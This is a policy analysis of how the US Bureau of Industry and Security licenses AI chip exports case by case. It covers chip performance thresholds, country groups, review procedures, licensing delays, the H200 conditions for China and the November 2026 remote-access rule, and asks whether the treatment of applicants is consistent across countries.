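# Case-by-case export licensing of AI chips: consistency across countries and effects on compliance

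## What is an AI chip export licence, and what would consistent licensing mean?

An AI chip export licence is permission from the United States government to send certain advanced computer chips to a named buyer abroad for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that determine which goods need a licence for which destinations and users. BIS decides many AI chip applications one at a time. How favourably it views an application at the outset depends on the buyer's country and on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. This raises the questions of whether similar applications get similar treatment, and whether uneven treatment changes how well companies and governments follow the rules.

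### The chips, and why the US controls them

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that carry out large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, so these chips are far faster at it than ordinary processors. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover tensor processing units, neural processors and chips designed for a single application.

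BIS (2023) widened the controls on the grounds that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. It held that China seeks such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also wanted to avoid undercutting US technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. Licensing is an attempt to serve both aims, whereas a flat ban would serve only the security aim.

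The legal basis for licensing is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS issues licences, screens applications against internal watch lists, checks how buyers use what they receive and investigates violations. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State make their own recommendations on applications. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes these roles in *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, drawing on a federal audit. The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a reseller may need a licence to ship a controlled chip from one foreign country to another or to pass it to a new owner in the same country. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on handling applications, a licence covers only the items, parties and end use that the applicant described, and a false or misleading statement in the application makes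 the licence void from the day of issue.

### How the rules measure a chip

The EAR rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The 2 is there because the industry counts that as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both already, so in practice the sum is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

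989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. Some chips can skip the zeros in sparse data, and their makers advertise the higher speed this allows, but the EAR use only the figure for dense data.

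In the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in the most tightly controlled category. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, more than three times that threshold. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 could also fall under the controls if they packed that performance into a small area of silicon. BIS added this second measure, performance density, because a buyer could otherwise assemble many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. TPP can also be summed across a data centre. One threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gave the figure as about 750.

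### Country Groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered Country Groups. Their main use is to settle whether a licence exception applies, meaning a standing permission to ship without an individual licence, and they also mark countries of particular concern, as the Export Compliance Training Institute, in *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, explained. For AI chips these matter most:

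| Group | What it marks |
|---|---|
| A:5 | Favoured destinations, including most close US allies |
| D:1 | National security concern |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern |
| D:5 | US arms embargo; includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |

Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules list it alongside the D:5 countries throughout. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

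The groups form only a rough ranking, because they overlap, have exceptions and change over time. Israel appears in both the A and the D tables of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. The 2023 chip rule exempted D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations that were also in A:5 or A:6. The United Arab Emirates is in A:5, but a footnote limits one important licence exception there to recipients that BIS has approved and named. BIS (2019) moved Venezuela from Group B, which brings favourable treatment for some exports, into groups D:1 to D:4.

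Since November 2023 the controls have applied by company as well as by location. They cover any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it operates. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Europe therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose.

### Review policies and outcomes

The chance of getting a licence depends largely on the review policy that the EAR attach to the application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless there is a strong reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no stated leaning. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of approval for most D:1 and D:4 destinations, and a presumption of denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies with headquarters there.

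Two countries can both be subject to case-by-case review and have quite different chances of approval, because the phrase describes how officials review an application and the test they apply is set separately. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the section of the EAR that contains the main chip controls, uses the phrase with several tests for different goods. One is whether an export could upset a region's military balance. Another is whether it carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to "an end use or end user of concern". For a further class of goods, officials will generally view applications favourably, case by case, which is close to a presumption of approval.

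The policy also affects whether firms apply. When BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms apply more readily under the milder policy (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A presumption of denial therefore prevents some sales by discouraging firms from applying.

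An application can end in four ways, according to BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs*, a guide to its online filing system: approved, approved with conditions, denied, or returned without action. The last means that BIS has sent the application back with neither approval nor denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, in *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023), listed five possible reasons:

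- the applicant asked for the application back;
- a licence exception already covers the shipment;
- the goods fall outside the Commerce Department's jurisdiction;
- required documents are missing;
- BIS could not reach the applicant for more information.

Only some of these are good for the exporter. If the shipment does need a licence, the exporter still cannot ship, and a resubmitted application counts as a new one, so BIS's decision period starts again.

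### Dates, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and broader controls took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme of country tiers and quotas, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. The revised review policy for China took effect on 15 January 2026. In June 2026 BIS issued guidance on companies headquartered in Macau and D:5 countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) linked the guidance to industry confusion after the May 2025 announcement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. On the same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee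 released records of chip licences for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

### Diversion and compliance

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place for which its export was not authorised. A buyer may route a shipment through a third country, or a subsidiary may order chips for a parent company that could not buy them itself. Remote access leaves the chip where it is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A jump in a neighbour's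 chip imports could therefore come from rental demand, smuggling, or both, and import figures alone do not show which.

Compliance means following the rules and the terms of a licence, and each party has different duties. Exporters must apply when they need a licence, tell BIS the truth, inform the other parties of the licence conditions, and act on warning signs about a customer. A customer's signed assurance does not excuse an exporter who had strong reason to doubt it. Exporters can also be too cautious. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that firms unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" and hold back lawful exports. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the text.

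For buyers, including resellers and data-centre operators, compliance means using the chips as described in the licence application, meeting the licence conditions and getting permission before passing the chips on. Some conditions also require buyers to check their own customers.

Host governments don't apply for or hold licences, so their compliance takes the form of cooperation. They can let US officials visit a buyer before BIS decides on an application, give formal assurances about how the chips will be used, and police their own ports and data centres. In November 2026, for example, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If a host government blocks a check on a buyer, BIS takes that into account when deciding the application, so an honest buyer can suffer for its government's choices.

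### Consistency across recipients

Licensing is consistent if similar applications receive similar decisions and terms regardless of the recipient's country, unless a stated criterion distinguishes them. Suppose that two cloud companies in different countries each ask for 1,000 H100s. Neither has Chinese owners, and they have similar security and customers. BIS could treat them alike or differently in three respects, and equal treatment in one does not imply equal treatment in the others.

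Consistent licensing could mean applying the same written criteria across countries. Anyone can partly check this by reading the regulations, but they can include rules that are not enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Export Administration Regulations in June 2026, a year after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that it would not enforce it, so a company that looked up its country's quota would have found one that BIS was not applying.

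Consistent licensing can mean making the same decision on similar facts. Checking this requires comparing the applications themselves, but the law requires BIS to keep most of their contents confidential. Approval rates are a poor substitute because firms seldom apply unless they expect to succeed, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*. Two countries could each have a 95 per cent approval rate even if the applications for one of them covered only the safest buyers.

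*The same conditions and waiting time.* Both companies may get a licence, but one may get it within two months while the other waits most of a year and must accept a volume limit and file monthly reports. The EAR require a decision, or a referral to the President, within 90 days. But the count excludes time spent on many pre-licence checks, assurances from the host government and some negotiations with the applicant, so both decisions could meet the deadline.

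Licensing can treat countries differently and still be consistent, because countries differ in diversion risk. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". One can dispute the evidence, or ask why another country with a similar record is not on the list, but the difference in treatment has a published reason. A difference can also seem odd and still be consistent by this definition, if the rule states it explicitly. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the January 2026 policy, an eligible chip gets case-by-case review if the buyer is in China but faces a presumption of denial if the buyer is a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

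Identical decisions can also be inconsistent. If BIS approves both cloud companies on the same terms even though one failed a security check that is important under the published criteria, it has treated different cases alike. Refusing two buyers when only one posed a risk is inconsistent for the same reason.

Consistency is hard to judge when officials have a reason for a decision but have not published it. The reason may be sound, and intelligence about a buyer often has to stay secret. But an applicant who cannot find out why it was refused a licence cannot tell whether officials applied the same reason to other companies.

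## Who decides a licence application, and on what grounds?

The Secretary of Commerce has the legal power to grant or refuse an export licence, and BIS normally uses it on the Secretary's behalf. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can object, and can take an unresolved dispute as far as the president. This procedure dates from 1995 and was still in force in 2026. From 2025, though, political appointees reportedly took much closer control of individual applications, and many exporters waited far longer for an answer.

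### From filing to decision

An exporter applies online and describes the goods, the buyer, the other companies involved and the intended use. Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, gives BIS nine days for a first screening. In that time BIS can ask for missing information, return the application because the shipment needs no licence, decide the case itself, or refer it to the other departments. Its officers consider the item and its use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they have.

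Licensing decisions depend heavily on what the exporter writes. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes the House Foreign Affairs Committee as finding that every Nvidia and AMD application in the China records it released rated the risk of diversion as "low". BIS can check a buyer on site before deciding, but it seldom does. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports 54 such pre-licence checks worldwide. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so it made fewer than one check for every 500 applications.

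After a referral, each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the application can pass through three dispute bodies. President Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, laid down the steps and time limits in Executive Order 12981:

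| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | BIS | 9 | – |
| Department review | State, Defense and Energy recommend | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom Commerce appoints | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of department heads | 11 | 5 |

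The last appeal is to the president. The days add up to 90, which is presumably where the 90-day limit on licensing decisions comes from.

Commerce has the most power in the lowest of the three bodies, the Operating Committee, whose chair hears the other departments and then decides alone. In the two bodies above it, State, Defense and Energy can outvote Commerce. To take a case to those bodies, a department needs a Senate-confirmed official to sign a written appeal within five days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in 2023 that the Operating Committee overrode other departments too often, and wanted it to decide by majority vote as well. The House committee cited a 60 per cent rise in decisions without consensus over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to Mondaq's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls For*. An exporter can give information to the Operating Committee in person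 but can't appeal to the bodies above it.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that might lead BIS to approve the application and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice.

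### The legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits export controls to two broad aims. One is to restrict exports that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential. The other is to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet international obligations. Officials must also consider the effect on the US economy. The Act does not define "national security" or "foreign policy".

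Some grounds for refusing a licence are more concrete. Officials must refuse an export that would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base, and Title 50 of the *United States Code* sets out what counts as harm. One example, which an economist could at least try to estimate, is the loss of American jobs held by people with the skills to keep making something the Pentagon is likely to buy.

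The January 2026 rule on chips for China combines measurable and open-ended tests. Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) reports that an outside laboratory confirms what the chips can do, and that China may receive no more than half the number sold to American customers. Officials with the same data should agree on both points, but competent officials could easily disagree about whether the Chinese buyer has shown "sufficient security procedures", which the rule also requires. Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales* reports that sceptics thought officials who followed the rule to the letter might approve nothing. BIS went on to approve about 880,000 chips in the first months.

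Officials can refuse an application that meets every numerical limit if they judge the sale contrary to national security or foreign policy. Foreign policy can also change between two applications even if nothing about the buyers has changed.

### Secret records, private letters and the courts

BIS does not publish its reasons for individual licensing decisions, and section 1761(h) of the Act protects the applications from disclosure. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can ask for them. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the committee that Congress had received a confidential list of applications for Nvidia's H200 chip, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

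A committee can publish such records if it decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The House committee did so that November and called the result the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). The best information outsiders have on AI chip licensing therefore comes from an exceptional use of congressional power.

BIS has a fair point that raw approval figures can mislead. In its 2023 statement, it noted that these figures leave out licence conditions, that exporters never fully use many of their licences, and that some applications are returned without action and never refiled. But this is also a reason to publish figures on conditions and returned applications.

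Even the reviewing departments may not see all the relevant information. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Commerce share all of it with them and consult them before changing licence conditions. Commerce agreed.

A refused applicant has little recourse in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials breached the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but not simply that a refusal was unreasonable. Clinton's order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that has waited a year can't sue under it to make BIS meet the 90-day limit.

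BIS can also require a company to get a licence for certain sales by writing to it privately. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. A competitor with a similar product may receive no letter and may not know that one exists. The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, seems to have begun this way. BIS's annual report includes the restriction among the year's achievements, but its list of regulatory changes contains no rule on the H20. Zheng (2026) reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 38 per cent of the 31 firms in a July 2026 survey for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, named the growing use of such non-standard tools as a challenge.

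### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The written procedure stayed in place, and a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still refers to Clinton's order. But BIS began pausing many licence reviews around 5 February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). An industry official with more than twenty years' experience told the publication, "I've never seen them stop like this." By August 2025, BIS had paused and resumed processing several times, according to the same publication's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant former official says* (2025).

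Political appointees also became more involved. Earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he has an IT system for doing so (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, carried by Transport Topics, April 2026). They also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. A person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. If the report about Kessler is right, it also weakens the appeal process, because he decides appeals as under secretary and could be reviewing his own refusal.

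The administration presents the closer scrutiny as an improvement. BIS's annual report accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and says that it granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. BIS granted 16 new licences for such companies in the last three quarters of 2025. The difference is strong evidence of a stricter policy towards those companies, but it does not explain why exporters selling to other buyers waited longer.

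It is unclear whether the dispute committees still work as Clinton's order requires. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS whether the first two still met regularly (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

On waiting times, BIS's averages and the industry surveys give very different pictures. The figures for early 2026 come from CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington think tank:

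| Applications covered | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All processed by BIS | Fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All processed by BIS | 2024 | 60 days on average |
| All processed by BIS | 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Chip exports to allies, from industry members | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| Firms with China as a main market | Early 2026 | 210 days (median) |
| Other surveyed firms | Early 2026 | 135 days (median) |

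Most of the rise in BIS's own average review time came before Trump took office in January 2025, so Kessler and the staff losses of 2025 can't explain it. The surveys suggest that waits then became much longer for some exporters. In the CSIS survey, 56 per cent of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and in the US-China Business Council's survey, 31 per cent had licences pending for one to two years.

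Neither survey is strong evidence about licensing as a whole. Each had 31 respondents, and CSIS found its firms through trade associations, so firms with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Its comparison between China and elsewhere is based on 20 firms for China and 7 for elsewhere. BIS's average is also limited because it covers only processed applications, for every kind of controlled goods, so an AI chip application that has been pending for a year doesn't raise it. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final approval stage for guidance from BIS's leaders.

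BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 but only about 30,500 in 2025, a fall of about a fifth. A person familiar with its operations blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent drop in applications submitted between 2024 and 2025. Delays may have caused part of that drop, since some firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain sales because licensing had become too unpredictable.

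BIS also lost experienced people. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, according to GAO. Bloomberg found from federal personnel data that headcount then fell by 101, or 19 per cent, by early 2026. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing had left. BIS's budget rose 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement staff.

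Delay also made personal access to officials more valuable. When companies complained, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. A small exporter with an identical application might have neither the connections nor the money to hire such a firm.

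### The dispute over H200 conditions

In December 2025, after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump decided to let the company sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks had backed H200 exports, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio had helped block an earlier plan to sell China a more advanced chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

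The departments still had to agree on licence conditions. Commerce reportedly finished its own review while State held out for tougher terms. Officials wanted Nvidia to find out, before it shipped anything, which cloud customers its buyers served, and to vet every buyer whose order exceeded a few thousand chips. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the first demand a deal-killer, and the company tried to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips.

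In January 2026 Teter joined a call with more than a dozen of the officials working on the terms. He mentioned a meeting he had attended with Trump and Huang about the sales and said, "He wants this to go fast." Semafor reported the exchange in November, citing people with access to a detailed account of the call, and Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays it. BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions and that all four departments approve the final version.

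Chinese buyers also commented on the draft licence conditions. Commerce gave the draft to Nvidia, which passed it to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies sent back edits, and Teter then presented their position to the US agencies at Kessler's request. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) attributes this account to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department defended the talks as longstanding practice and said they had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions".

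The president wanted speed, but the review was still slow. By early February the government had been willing for about two weeks to approve sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Nvidia therefore caused some of the delay. On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. Nvidia later said the whole review took more than half a year.

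*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If that account and Bloomberg's are both right, Kessler was hurrying these applications while his personal reviews slowed ordinary ones. Few exporters could invoke the president in front of a dozen officials, though talks about licence conditions may be routine.

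### How much discretion is justified?

Some discretion is hard to avoid because part of the evidence against a buyer may come from intelligence, and a full public explanation would help the buyer and its suppliers work out what US agencies know. That is a good reason to withhold facts about particular buyers, but a much weaker one for withholding totals, such as how many applications BIS refused for each country and how long its decisions took.

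Risks also change faster than regulations, but a government can change its policy quickly and still publish the new criteria. Trump allowed H200 sales after concluding that they carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). BIS turned the new policy into a published rule within about five weeks.

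Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, praised the move from national chip caps to confidential case-by-case requirements, which she considered stricter. Outsiders can't check this while the requirements stay confidential.

The argument that licences give the government bargaining power is the hardest to reconcile with consistency. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks endorsed a social media post saying a House bill on chip licences would handicap the president in positioning the United States against China. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. Both men assume that licences can be useful in negotiations, which is true only if the government can grant or withhold them for reasons unrelated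 to the buyer. Two equally safe buyers may therefore get different answers because one buyer's government has offered Washington something and the other's has not.

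## What do the rules now require for each country?

Officials use their discretion within written rules, which already treat buyers very differently. Since 19 November 2026, whether an AI chip needs a licence has depended on where the chip is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and who will use the chip over a network.

Most of the detail is in two BIS rules. The January 2026 rule covers China and Macau, and the November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers most other cases. The November rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS is taking comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including a largely unenforced requirement for a licence to send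 the most powerful AI chips to any country. That requirement was still in the June text of eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026).

As of December 2026, the position is:

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Review policy | Stated criteria | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Macau: chips below the January limits, sent from the US | Yes | Case by case | Chip performance, volume cap, US supply, customer checks, US testing | No general exemption |
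| China and Macau: all other shipments; the rest of D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial | None listed | No general exemption |
| Companies elsewhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial | None listed | A licence exception in some cases |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | Case by case | The country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS | Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent, if the exporter reports monthly |
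| Other D:1 and D:4 countries | Yes | Probably a presumption of approval, as in 2023 | BIS's summary gives none | Countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Unclear | BIS's summary gives none | Deals involving only pre-approved entities |
| All other countries | No | – | – | – |
| Data centres anywhere that give D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Case by case | BIS's summary gives none | Commercial recommender systems |

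The rows overlap. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company may fall under both the Malaysian row and the last row. The last row can also apply to a company in a country that needs no licence.

### China and Macau

Chips for China qualify for case-by-case review only if they fall below two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters because a chip running a large model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The manufacturers' published speeds for dense 16-bit operations give these results:

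| Chip | Trillion operations per second | × 16 bits = TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X's TPP is less than 0.5 per cent below the limit, which suggests officials chose the limit with that chip in mind. The B200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has 1.7 times the permitted TPP and also exceeds the memory limit.

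The milder policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States for users in China or Macau. An application to ship an H200 from a warehouse in Singapore to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does an application to ship one from the United States to Russia.

The applicant must also make a series of certifications, some much more precise than others. If the applicant neither provides them nor commits to providing them before export, the application goes back to a presumption of denial.

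The volume cap is among the more precise:

TPP sent to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for US use

If US customers have received a million units, the cap is 500,000. The cap is measured in units in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the regulation, but both measures give the same result for a single model with a fixed TPP. The US figure covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so the cap rises with each US sale and is zero for a chip with no US customers. If the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS has approved for China were all one model and exporters shipped every one, US customers would need to have received at least 1.76 million. The text does not specify whether an exporter must count other companies' shipments of the same chip, which a reseller might be unable to find out.

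The supply certifications are less precise. The applicant must certify that the exports won't delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that making the chips for China won't divert capacity at the world's chip factories from similar or better chips for US users. The rule doesn't specify how long a normal lead time is or how to prove what a factory would otherwise have made. When factories are full, almost any chip made for China could be said to displace one for an American buyer.

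The customer checks are detailed about what the applicant must disclose but vague about how good the customer's procedures must be. The applicant must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the deal or will get remote access;
- describe how the recipient screens its own customers, and the physical security of the site;
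- list the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran;
- verify that a recipient who rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the learned numbers that make up a model) to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

BIS calls for "rigorous" customer screening but sets no minimum standard for it.

The testing requirement is much more exact. A US-headquartered laboratory must test the chips on US territory before every shipment, and it may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal. It can test a sample it chooses from each batch. It confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips are no higher than the application stated. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case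 review until they tell BIS they have found another qualified laboratory.

The policy is also linked to a 25 per cent tariff. Because the testing has to take place in the United States, chips made abroad must enter the country before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis noted that a US tariff increase introduced at the same time covers chips with the same performance thresholds. Chips imported to support the US technology supply chain and domestic manufacturing are exempt. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* concluded that the milder review policy appears to be tied to chips on which importers have first paid the tariff, and that the two measures together carry out President Trump's promise of December 2025 to allow H200 sales in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The tariff may not equal 25 per cent of the revenue, since it depends on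 the value the importer declares and not on what the Chinese customer pays. Payment of the tariff is not among the certifications, so on paper it does not improve an application's chances.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The 2023 licence requirement for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Some exporters had been unsure of this, and BIS confirmed it in guidance dated 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) reported.

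Whether a licence requirement was enforced depended on which rule had created it. The requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the pause in enforcement did not apply to it. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the pause covered only controls based on destination, and only in transactions that did not involve companies from D:5 countries or Macau. In mid-2026, a German company in Malaysia could therefore receive a shipment without a licence, but a Chinese-owned company there could not.

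BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the EAR to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, and BIS gave no reason for treating them more strictly than buyers in China. The reason may be that the January conditions let BIS count and test chips on their way to China, but BIS could attach the same conditions to a shipment from the United States to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore. If an application falls under more than one review policy, the January rule's policy takes priority. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia should therefore expect a presumption of denial rather than the case-by-case review that other Malaysian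 companies get.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to these five countries, re-export them there from another country, or transfer them between companies within one of them. Officials review applications case by case. They consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

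Both factors describe the buyer's government, not the buyer. A careful bank and a newly formed shell company in Singapore would score the same on both. The factors can help officials distinguish Singapore from Indonesia, but to distinguish two applicants in Singapore, officials must rely on the general grounds that apply to every licence. An applicant also can't do much to improve its country's customs service. By contrast, a company applying to supply China must certify a long list of things, most of them about its own product, supply and customers.

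BIS's summary of the rule gives no measure of either factor, such as the number of end-use checks a government allowed or the number of smuggling cases it prosecuted. Without one, a government that wants better treatment for its companies has to guess what would earn it.

BIS also describes the risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in the summary but "unacceptable" in the background section. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) uses both terms, "higher-than-normal and/or unacceptable". The difference affects which countries belong on the list. Perhaps half the world has a higher-than-normal risk, depending on what counts as normal. But if the risk were unacceptable, a presumption of denial would make more sense than case-by-case review.

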